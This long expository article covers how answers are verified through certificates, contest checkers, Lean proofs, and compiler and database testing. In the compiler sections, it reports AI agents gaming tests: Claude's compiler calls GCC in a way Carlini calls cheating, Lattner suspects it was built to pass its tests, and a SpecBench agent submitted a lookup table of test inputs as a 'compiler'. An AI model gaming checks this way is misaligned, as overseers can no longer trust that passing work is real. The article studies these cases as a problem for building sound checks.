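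Claims that an answer is the best possible also need certificates. Suppose that, with the original two dependencies, A takes three hours, B two and C four, and any number of jobs can run at once. Starting A and B immediately and C after three hours finishes everything in seven hours. To show that no schedule is faster, the solver names the chain from A to C. Those two jobs can't overlap and together take seven hours, so every schedule takes at least seven.

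Programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT) routinely use certificates. The input is a list of clauses such as "*x* or not *y*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If the answer is yes, the program gives the choice, which anyone can check by substituting it into the clauses. A "no" needs a proof. For example, no choice satisfies the four clauses "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*". The first two force *x* to be true, because if *x* were false, *y* would have to be both true and false. The last two force *x* to be false in the same way, which is a contradiction.

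Real proofs contain millions of such steps, and their format affects how long checking takes. The documentation of Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof-checking language Lean, compares two formats, DRAT and LRAT. Most SAT solvers can export DRAT, which lists each new clause but not why it follows, so the checker has to work that out again. LRAT includes the reason for each clause, so checking takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Programmers have also proved some LRAT checkers correct. *SAT Solver-Prover in Lean 4* describes a small solver that is itself checked by Lean, which verifies that the program always finishes and that its output has one of the two permitted forms.

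In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on a question that Ron Graham had popularised, which asks whether one can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. A list showing which group each number belongs to is enough to prove that the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way. The proof that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes, and *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) called it the longest computer proof up to then.

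Some certificates are long only because of their format. Resolution, the style of reasoning in the *x* and *y* example, needs exponentially long proofs to show that *n* + 1 pigeons don't fit into *n* holes with at most one pigeon per hole. The same fact has short proofs in formats that allow adding inequalities. But nobody has found a format that keeps proofs short for every unsatisfiable list of clauses, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

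Blum and Kannan showed how to check answers to some problems without a short certificate. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program reports that networks G and H are not isomorphic, a claim with no known short certificate in general. The checker secretly picks G or H at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program on G and the scrambled copy. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "isomorphic" whenever the copy came from G and "not isomorphic" whenever it came from H. If they are isomorphic, the program cannot tell which network the copy came from, so its answer fails to match the checker's choice half the time, and repeated trials expose the error. As in Freivalds' test, this works only if the program cannot predict the random choice.

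### Checkers in programming contests

Contest organisers rarely ask for certificates. Their checkers read the input, the contestant's output and the judges' own answer, which replaces the certificate when the task asks for the best solution. If the task is to find a shortest route, the checker follows the contestant's route, confirms that each road exists, adds up the distances and compares the total with the judges' total. Different shortest routes all have the same length, so this use of a reference solution causes no false rejects as long as the reference is right. A well-written checker also reports an error by the judges if a contestant finds a valid route shorter than theirs.

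The test inputs also need checking. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the job-ordering task. If a test input contains a loop of dependencies, no correct answer exists and every submission fails. In their system, one AI agent therefore writes a program that generates inputs, and another writes a program that checks them against the problem's rules. Professional judges make such mistakes too. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an invalid test case.

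Contest websites mostly keep their tests private, so researchers who want to train models on contest problems have to make their own. Wang and colleagues list seven earlier datasets and benchmarks, none of which had custom checkers. But in *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that 25.4% of the 26,600 problems in their HardTests dataset needed more than a plain comparison of outputs.

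HardTests used GPT-4o to write programs that generate ordinary, extreme and deliberately awkward inputs. It ran up to eight human-written solutions on these inputs and kept the results if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. For problems where plain comparison fails, GPT-4o also wrote a function that takes the input and two outputs and decides whether the outputs are equivalent. The process cost about 23 cents per problem.

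Such a function still starts from a reference output, and it can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. One suggestion in the prompt is to compare outputs as sets when order doesn't matter. In the job-ordering task, that comparison would accept all six orders of A, B and C, including the four wrong ones. A good function for this task has to check the dependencies given in the input, and then it no longer needs the reference output.

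He and colleagues compared the verdicts of their tests, HardTests, with official verdicts. Among correct programs written by GPT-4o, 96% passed HardTests, while 75% passed the tests of an older dataset, TACO. Of all the GPT-4o programs that passed HardTests, 93% were correct, compared with 88% for TACO. For a weaker model on the hardest problems, 44% of the programs that passed HardTests were wrong. These figures cover the test inputs, the expected outputs and the method of comparing outputs together, so they don't isolate the effect of the custom checkers.

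He and colleagues also trained a small model on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and tried it on 105 new problems. Before training, at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 56% of the new problems. This rose to 65% with HardTests and 57% with TACO. Success on a single attempt changed little, rising from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTests and falling to 37.0% with TACO.

Later projects put more work into the checkers. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) had a language model write a checker and a model then review and repair it, which raised the pass rate by 27.5% on 700 problems that needed a checker. *AutoCode* (2025) had a model write three candidate checkers, along with 40 example outputs and the verdict each should get, and kept the candidate that matched the most verdicts. Since the same model wrote the examples and the checkers, a misreading of the problem can affect both.

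*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to attack the checker before anyone relies on it. The agent submits plausible wrong outputs and correct outputs that differ from the reference, and any wrong verdict leads to a repair. To avoid repairing a checker because of a mistaken example, the agent uses tiny inputs and a second model reviews each case. People had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking an answer is itself difficult, such as deciding whether two networks are isomorphic. Contest problems suit all this work because they come with precise statements and many known right and wrong submissions.

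### Machine-checked proofs

The most general certificate is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Lean is a formal language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. The same kernel can check a proof of any theorem stated in the language, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

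This makes it possible to judge answers to problems that nobody has solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 open mathematical problems. One contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method unless P = NP. No benchmark author could have supplied a reference solution. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that this proof and some of the others came with Lean certificates, at a time when humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but Lean could still check its proof.

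Three weeks later, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also with a Lean proof. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a form of SAT with three variables per clause, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation that a Claude model had discovered, with a formal version in Lean.

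In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). No one could read all of it carefully, but a reader needs only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses to know what Lean has checked.

### What people still have to check

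Software can confirm that a Lean proof adds no unapproved axioms and doesn't use `sorry`, the keyword for leaving a gap. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Bill Gasarch explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that the concern is mistakes in translating the theorem, not bugs in Lean. Such a mistake could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the intended one.

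Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement of the 3-SAT result and found that it expresses the intended result correctly, though with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper gives. Fortnow notes the same difference in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The weaker bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

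Szeider also worked out that the algorithm saves no time on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, where it simply tries every possibility. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit, so no test run could have shown the improvement that Lean verified. The specification describes how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't mean that SAT solvers will be faster in practice.

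A second translation problem arises when an AI system writes a proof in ordinary language and then converts it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the factored form gives −1 and the original gives 1. ChatGPT was supposed to write this argument in Lean, but it found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance of this proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

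Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. To bound a certain function, the paper uses information about four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check on the paper's intermediate steps. They also prove that, in their formal model, resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation in every case.

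When the task is to establish a theorem, the Lean proof is the answer and the written version doesn't matter. But if the task is to write a correct explanation, a verifier that accepts it because a Lean version compiles will accept some incorrect explanations. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for grading written proofs, therefore checks individual steps and counts a Lean result as evidence only if the formal statement matches the original claim.

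### Whether coding benchmarks should require proofs

A proof can also cover the inputs that an output checker doesn't test. For the job-ordering program, the theorem would be that for every set of jobs without circular dependencies, the output contains each job once and respects every dependency. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues want benchmarks to include tasks in which the solver must prove such a theorem about its own code.

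If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes *k* random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Carefully chosen inputs are better than random ones at catching faults, but only faults that somebody anticipated. An error in Java's standard binary search went unnoticed for nearly a decade because it appeared only with very large arrays.

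Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often models could prove their own code correct, using two benchmarks of small Lean functions with formal specifications. On the 189 tasks of Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests. It proved 29 of them correct and could neither prove nor disprove the other 113 in up to 50 attempts at each. On the 153 tasks of VeriBench, 60 of its programs passed the tests, and it proved one correct. Models have since written far longer Lean proofs, so these results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

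Neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.1 could disprove any program that had passed the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests accepted bad code. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of these programs are probably correct, but argue that a user has no verified reason to trust them. That is a fair point about safety-critical software, but for a benchmark score the rate of wrong verdicts matters more.

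The stronger evidence comes from six bugs in SWE-bench projects. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's tests, but a short Lean specification based on the issue rules it out. One bug was in a SymPy function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given (1, 0), it therefore accepted (1, 0), which leaves both items in place. The Lean specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position.

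That specification also has a gap, because a function that rejects every candidate satisfies it. Amrollahi and colleagues left the gap deliberately, since they wanted each specification to capture only the property that the bug violated. But if the specification were used to judge a new solution, it would have the same fault as the dependency check that accepts an empty list.

Even specifications that experts meant to be complete often aren't. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis in *VeriEquivBench* that found 10% of a set of expert-written specifications were wrong. Their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. They give the example of a search function that should return the position of an item, or −1 if the item is absent. If the specification requires only that the result lie between −1 and the last position, a program that always returns −1 can be proved to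 satisfy it.

The other main objection is the effort required. The six SWE-bench specifications have a median length of 28 lines and can be reused for every later model. But Amrollahi and colleagues chose the six from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project. They also acknowledge that tools are still missing for proving things about programs with many files, stored data or simultaneous processes. A reviewer must also confirm that the Lean model behaves like the original Python. Some requests aren't precise enough to formalise, such as the Pyreverse user's wish for "something like" a certain label in a diagram.

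Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic test for specifications that are too weak. Their method uses a proof tool to try to show that any output satisfying the specification must equal the code's output. If the specification for a maximum function requires only that the result be at least as large as the first number, the proof fails because many other results also meet that requirement. However, the test is reliable only when each input has one right output. A correct specification of the job-ordering task allows both ABC and BAC, but any given program returns only one of them, so the method would mark that specification as too weak.

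## How compiler tests judge a compiler by what its programs do

A compiler translates source code into machine code, which a processor runs. One source file has many correct translations. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compares several translations of a C function that adds two whole numbers. With full optimisation, GCC, a widely used free compiler, produces two instructions, one to add the numbers and one to return the sum. Without optimisation, GCC first copies both numbers to memory. A compiler that Anthropic's Claude models wrote also copies them to memory, but uses eight bytes for each number where GCC uses four. Given 3 and 4, all three versions should return 7.

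The C standard, which serves as the specification, defines what a program must do when it runs and leaves the choice of instructions to the compiler. A test that expected GCC's machine code would therefore reject a correct compiler that chose different instructions, and it would reject GCC itself once someone improved the optimiser. Testers instead treat the compiler as the submission and a C program as one input to it. They compile the program, run the result and observe what it does. They still need a way to tell whether the program did the right thing, which is known as the oracle problem.

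### Programs that check their own results

A test program can have the right answers built in. GCC's developers maintain a collection of such programs, called the torture suite. According to GCC's *C Language Testsuites*, the suite contains code fragments that "have historically broken easily". Each fragment runs at several optimisation settings, because some faults appear at only one of them.

LLVM, the project behind the rival compiler Clang, has copied these programs into its own tests. One program in LLVM's *Add GCC Torture Suite Sources* defines a function that checks whether a text contains any of the characters `*`, `V`, `S` and `n`. The program aborts if the function answers yes for "ee" or no for "*e". Otherwise it exits normally, which counts as a pass. The rules of C determine both correct answers, so every correct compiler passes, whatever machine code it produces.

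The tests report only success or failure. Taylor (2010) explains in *On the use of abort() in the testsuite* that the suite can also run on small devices connected by a serial cable, which don't reliably return a more detailed result.

Some programs in the suite check more than correctness. GCC's *Test Idioms* describes how to test whether a compiler removes code that can never run. The test calls a nonexistent function inside that code, so the program builds only if the compiler removes it. The C standard doesn't require this optimisation, so the test can reject a correct compiler. According to GCC's documentation, nobody has cleanly separated the correctness tests from the tests of code quality. This makes little difference to GCC's developers, who want both, but it matters when someone uses the suite to judge another compiler.

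A bad compiler can also pass self-checking tests. A fake compiler that turned every source file into a program that does nothing but exit normally would pass the "ee" test and every other test that signals success by exiting normally. The larger problem is that someone has to work out each answer in advance, which limits how many programs a suite can contain and how complicated they can be.

### Random programs and disagreeing compilers

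Differential testing works without expected outputs. The tester compiles the same program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and investigates any difference in what they do. McKeeman named the method in 1998. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, the method's best-known tool for C, which generates random programs.

A Csmith program takes no input. It performs a long series of random calculations, combines the final values of its global variables into one number, called a checksum, and prints it. If the versions built by two compilers print the same checksum and the version built by a third prints a different one, the tester suspects the third compiler. The tester then cuts the program down to a few lines that still show the difference, because compiler developers ignore bug reports based on huge random programs.

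One such bug was in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1. A three-statement function stored 1 in one variable and 255 in another, then returned whether the first was greater than the second. The compiled function returned 1, meaning true.

The comparison is fair only if the program has a single correct result, and many C programs don't. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, for which a compiler may do anything. Yang and colleagues found that recent compilers treated `(x+1)>x` as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer, which would make the expression false. The standard allows both. It also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the evaluation order of a function's arguments, where the compiler may choose among several options. If a test program depended on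 any of this, it could print different checksums when built with two correct compilers, and one compiler would look faulty.

Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these cases. It uses some precautions while writing the program and builds others into the program itself:

| Hazard | Precaution while writing | Precaution while running |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a variable before it has a value | Give variables a starting value and forbid jumps past it | None needed |
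| Integer overflow | Limit loop counters | Do arithmetic through functions that check for overflow |
| Going outside an array | Limit loop counters | Force the position into range |
| Following an empty pointer | Track what each pointer can refer to | Check the pointer first |
| Results that depend on evaluation order | Track what each expression reads and changes | None needed |

Csmith generates a program piece by piece and discards any piece that fails these checks. For example, it discards `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because the sum would then depend on which part the program evaluates first. The standard also leaves some details to each compiler, such as the size of an integer, so testers compare only compilers that make the same choices.

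Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Yang and colleagues roughly estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

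GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's suite raised the share of GCC's code that ran during testing only slightly, from 75.13% to 75.58%. The existing suite had evidently run much of the faulty code without combining language features in the ways that triggered the bugs.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. Its unproved parts produced some wrong results. But in about six years of processor time, the team found none of the optimiser bugs that appeared in every other compiler they tested.

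Yang and colleagues note that differential testing misses a bug if all the compilers share it. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong checksum, and they suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in different ways.

A generator also can't find faults in features that it never uses. The 2011 version of Csmith left out text strings, floating-point numbers, recursion, dynamic memory and several other parts of C. It wrote only valid programs, so it couldn't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), who built a second generator called YARPGen, observe that a generator's biases eventually stop it from finding the bugs that remain in a compiler. After Csmith had apparently reached that point with GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more bugs in them. *GapForge* (2026), a method that uses a language model to write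 test programs, exposed eight crashes and four mistranslations in the two compilers.

### Removing code that a given input never reaches

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) introduced a way to test a single compiler by comparing two programs instead of two compilers. Programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if *P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

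The following program reads a number *n* and adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, leaving out those above 10:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    int n, total = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        if (i > 10) {
            total -= i;
        }
        total += i;
    }
    printf("%d\n", total);
    return 0;
}
```

For the input 4, the original program prints 10 and never runs the line `total -= i;`. Deleting that line gives a variant that must also print 10 for the input 4. The tester runs both programs only on 4 because their outputs can differ for other inputs. For the input 12, the original prints 55 and the variant prints 78.

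The compiler doesn't know that the input will be 4, so its translation of the variant has to work for every possible input. Without the deleted line, the loop is a plain sum, and an optimising compiler may replace it with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If the compiler used *n*(*n* − 1)/2 by mistake, the variant would print 6. The tester would have found a bug that the original program didn't trigger, without knowing in advance what either program should print.

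Le and colleagues automated this in a tool called Orion. It compiles a program without optimisation, runs it, and records the output and which lines ran. It then deletes a random selection of the statements that didn't run, compiles this variant at each optimisation setting, and compares its output with the recorded one. About eight variants per program worked well. The requirement that the two outputs match is a simple metamorphic relation.

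Orion found a bug in Clang that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". It did so by altering a torture-suite program that every tested compiler had handled correctly. The program passes small records, each with three one-byte fields, to a function that aborts if any value is wrong. Every value is right, so none of the function's ten calls to `abort` runs, and Orion deleted five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy into its caller. According to LLVM's developers, one optimisation then read a three-byte record as if it had four bytes, and another treated that read as undefined behaviour and left out the instructions that filled in the record.

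In eleven months, the developers of GCC and LLVM confirmed 147 bugs that Le and colleagues had reported, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM, and fixed 110 of them. Of the 147 bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 made it crash, and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. A contributor to *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a discussion on LLVM's forum, links to the project's page and gives a later total of 1,602 bugs, 1,007 of them fixed.

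All but four of the 195 original reports, which included duplicates, came from altered Csmith programs. In *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, John Regehr suggests that Csmith programs are good starting points because so much of their code never runs. Regehr, who helped create Csmith, also notes that nobody had yet compared Csmith alone with Csmith plus alterations on an equal testing budget. The bug counts therefore don't show which approach finds more bugs.

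Orion only deletes code that didn't run, so it doesn't add undefined behaviour. But if the original program already has some, the outputs can differ even if the compiler has no fault. The method also misses faults that affect both programs equally. If a compiler always translated `+=` as `-=`, the original and the variant above would both print −10, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error, though a self-checking program or a comparison with a second compiler would.

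### Claude's C compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic used compiler tests to direct a team of AI agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks without internet access. Carlini specified some of the design and ran each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code.

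Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests, believing that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the verifier was "nearly perfect". The tests came from existing compiler suites and from open-source programs that the compiler had to build. Carlini also watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

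The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including the torture suite. It also built working versions of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. The code it generated ran slower than GCC's does with optimisation turned off.

A test suite has many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. But the Linux kernel is one large program, and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini therefore compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. When only one file is faulty and each round halves the number of candidates, ten rounds are enough to find it among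 1,000 files. This let the agents fix bugs in different files at the same time. Some files worked separately but failed as a pair, and finding those took a further search.

This is differential testing in which one compiler, GCC, is assumed to be always correct. The assumption is reasonable because people already use GCC to build Linux. The test requires only that code from Claude's compiler work alongside GCC's code in a running kernel, not that the two compilers produce the same machine code.

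The finished compiler still relied on GCC to compile the code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Linux starts there in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kilobytes for this code. Claude's compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but that code took up more than 60 kilobytes. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here" by calling GCC. The ARM and RISC-V versions don't need GCC for this stage. For the demonstration video, Carlini also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

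Linux does start, so a test that checks only for that will accept this. But Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, and nobody can tell from the finished kernel's behaviour which compiler produced each part of it. Building Linux on a machine without GCC would have tested that requirement.

### Whether the tests had shaped the compiler too much

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the source code two weeks later in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and real progress, but argued that several design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests". The most serious example is its handling of system headers, which are files such as `stdio.h` that describe the functions a program can use and contain much messier code than ordinary programs do. Lattner wrote that the compiler appeared not to read these files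 and instead to have the definitions its tests needed built in. He concluded that it would not work well beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

The point about headers is probably too broad. When *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* printed the intermediate text for a program that uses `stdio.h`, Claude's compiler produced 3,361 lines and GCC produced 855. The extra lines were blank space and markers from expanding the headers, so Claude's compiler seems to have read at least some of the headers. The wider prediction, that the compiler would fail on programs unlike its tests, was easier to check.

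Someone had already run random programs through the compiler and reported the results on the project's page. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These rates aren't directly comparable with its 99% pass rate on the torture suite, because torture tests are mostly short fragments, while a Csmith program often has thousands of lines, and one mistake anywhere can change its checksum.

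Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen programs until one failed, reduced it to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug. One such program divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1119164001, but Claude's compiler got it wrong. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs revealed no further errors.

The Csmith result is more informative of the two because Codex had worked only from failures that YARPGen found, so the fixes seem to have corrected general faults instead of special cases. If the Csmith programs are a random sample, zero failures in 200,000 means the true failure rate is very likely below 1.5 in 100,000. This bound applies only to the parts of C that Csmith uses, and Regehr expects other bugs outside them.

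This partly supports Lattner. A compiler that had passed nearly all of a strong suite contained 11 basic errors, mostly ones Regehr would expect from someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully. He doesn't think he ever found a bug like them in GCC. But he also writes that the compiler turned out to be repairable, when it could easily have been too specialised for its original tests for anyone to fix. The agents had built something close to a general compiler, with faults that the suite didn't cover.

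One of the 11 bugs made the compiler convert numbers to the wrong type before a division. Orion's method would probably have missed it, because the compiler would make the same mistake in the original program and the variant. Comparison with GCC exposes it. However, Lattner believes that Claude learned from the source code of GCC and LLVM and in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. If so, Claude's compiler could have inherited other faults from GCC, and comparing the two would not reveal them.

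Another gap concerns programs that a compiler should reject. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* finds that Claude's compiler handles many rare features of C but fails to report many errors that the standard requires a compiler to detect. For example, it accepts arithmetic on whole records, which has no meaning in C. The article attributes this to the training data, since published source code mostly compiles. The tests may also be part of the explanation. The main parts of the torture suite contain programs that should compile, and GCC keeps the ones that should not in a separate directory, so a compiler's failure to check for these errors would not lower its score on the main parts.

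### Fixed tests and fresh ones

An agent that can see a fixed set of test programs may be able to pass them without writing a compiler. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. The table would almost certainly fail on any new program from Csmith.

Random programs lose this advantage if the tester keeps reusing them. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write another C compiler for $44.38 in model fees, and included 100 Csmith programs among its tests. At first, 61 passed, 29 failed to build, six were mistranslated, and four timed out under both this compiler and Clang. After repairs, 93 passed and the other seven timed out under both compilers. A later version gave the same results.

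The repeated check shows that later work didn't undo the repairs. It is weak evidence about how the compiler would handle other programs, because all three rounds used the same 100 programs. Csmith can generate a large program in a few seconds, so a new set of 100 would have taken minutes.

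## How database tests find wrong answers without knowing the right one

A database engine such as SQLite or MySQL stores data in tables and answers queries about it. In SQL, the language most engines use, a query describes which rows to return, and the engine chooses how to find them. A part of the engine called the optimiser looks for a fast method. It may use an index, which works like the index of a book, to avoid reading the whole table. If a faulty optimiser skips a matching row, the engine returns a list that looks normal but lacks that row. The engine doesn't crash or report an error, so the program that requested the list continues with wrong data.

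Testers call it a logic bug when a database returns a wrong result. Rigger (2022) gives an example from MySQL with two tables of one row each, one containing 0.0 and the other −0.0. The two numbers are equal, so a query for matching rows should return one pair, but MySQL returned none. Tools that generate random queries had already found many crashes in the major engines, but they can't recognise a wrong result, so database testers face the oracle problem too.

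### Comparing one engine with another

Differential testing, which compiler testers use, is an obvious solution. In 1998, Slutz applied it to database engines in a tool called RAGS, which found many bugs. But Rigger and Su (2020), in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, explain that the method works only for the small part of SQL that all engines share, because each engine has its own dialect. For example, 3/2 is 1.5 in MySQL and 1 in SQLite, and each result is correct under that engine's rules. Engines can also share a bug, as compilers can.

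Row order causes another problem. Without an `ORDER BY` clause, an engine may return rows in any order, so two correct engines can produce different lists.

SQLite's developers handle both problems in a program called sqllogictest. SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* describes how it runs a script of queries on a reference engine, such as MySQL, and records the results. It then runs the script on the engine under test and compares. These are reference-derived tests, but the program first removes differences that don't matter. Some of this clean-up can also hide real errors:

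| Harmless difference | What sqllogictest can do | Error this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Order of rows | Sort the rows as text | Wrong order, if the query specified one |
| Order of rows and of values within them | Sort all values, ignoring rows | Values attached to the wrong rows |
| Number of decimal places | Print three | An error in the fourth |
| Display of missing values | Print "NULL" | The text "NULL" in place of a missing value |

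For example, if the right rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), sorting all the values gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The wrong rows (1, 4) and (3, 2) give the same list. The script's author chooses the sorting method for each query and can leave the results unsorted when the query specifies an order.

When SQL dialects differ, the test author can write two versions of a query and mark which engines should run each. For example, MySQL runs `a DIV b`, using its operator for whole-number division, and the others run `a/b`. If the two versions share a label, the program checks that their results match. Some differences are easier to avoid. SQLite sorts missing values first and most other engines sort them last, so SQLite's developers advise against `ORDER BY` in queries that might return missing values.

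The method scales because a short script can generate thousands of queries and the reference engine supplies the answers. When Rigger and Su tested SQLite, its developers were already running about 7.2 million such queries, yet the engine still had logic bugs. Many of the bugs Rigger and Su found, in SQLite and other engines, involved features that only one engine has.

### Splitting a table with a condition

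The labels in sqllogictest can also link two differently written queries that should give the same result on a single engine. This is a metamorphic relation, like the one that Orion uses to test compilers. A tester runs a program *f* on related inputs *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ and checks that the outputs *f*(*q*₁), …, *f*(*q*ₖ) satisfy a relation *R* that holds for every correct program. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180° minus that angle, so a tester who gets different results for 40° and 140° knows the program is wrong without knowing the sine of 40°.

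The best-known relations for databases come from Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich, who built them into the tool SQLancer. One of their methods, ternary logic partitioning, uses the way SQL handles missing values, which it marks as NULL. Comparing NULL with anything gives "unknown" instead of true or false, and negating unknown also gives unknown. As Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* points out, the condition "P or not P" is therefore not always true, so a query that uses it can leave rows out.

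Take a table `t` with one column, `x`, that contains 1, NULL and 3, and the condition `x = 1`:

| Row | Value of `x = 1` | Query that must return the row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | `SELECT x FROM t WHERE x = 1` |
| 3 | False | `SELECT x FROM t WHERE NOT (x = 1)` |
| NULL | Unknown | `SELECT x FROM t WHERE (x = 1) IS NULL` |

Every row belongs to exactly one of these queries. Together their results must therefore contain 1, NULL and 3, the same rows as `SELECT x FROM t`. For any query *Q* without a condition and any condition *p*,

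*Q* = *Q*(*p*) ⊎ *Q*(not *p*) ⊎ *Q*(*p* is unknown),

where ⊎ combines lists and keeps duplicates. The order of the rows doesn't matter.

The missing pair in MySQL breaks this relation. With no condition, the query returns the pair (0.0, −0.0). MySQL omitted it when the condition was that the two numbers were equal, and it doesn't belong in the other two parts, so the three parts together are one row short. Rigger notes that testers could find this bug without accurately understanding the rules.

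Faults in handling NULL also break the relation. In January 2026, mu mu reported one in MySQL in *UNION ALL + AND + WHERE IS UNKNOWN query results are incorrect*. The query builds a list from two copies of a table, each supplying NULL, 0 and 1, so the list has six values. The part of the query for "unknown" should return the two NULLs, but it returned nothing. If the other two parts work, they return two rows each, so the total is four rows instead of six. On the table with 1, NULL and 3, the same kind of mistake would return only 1 and 3.

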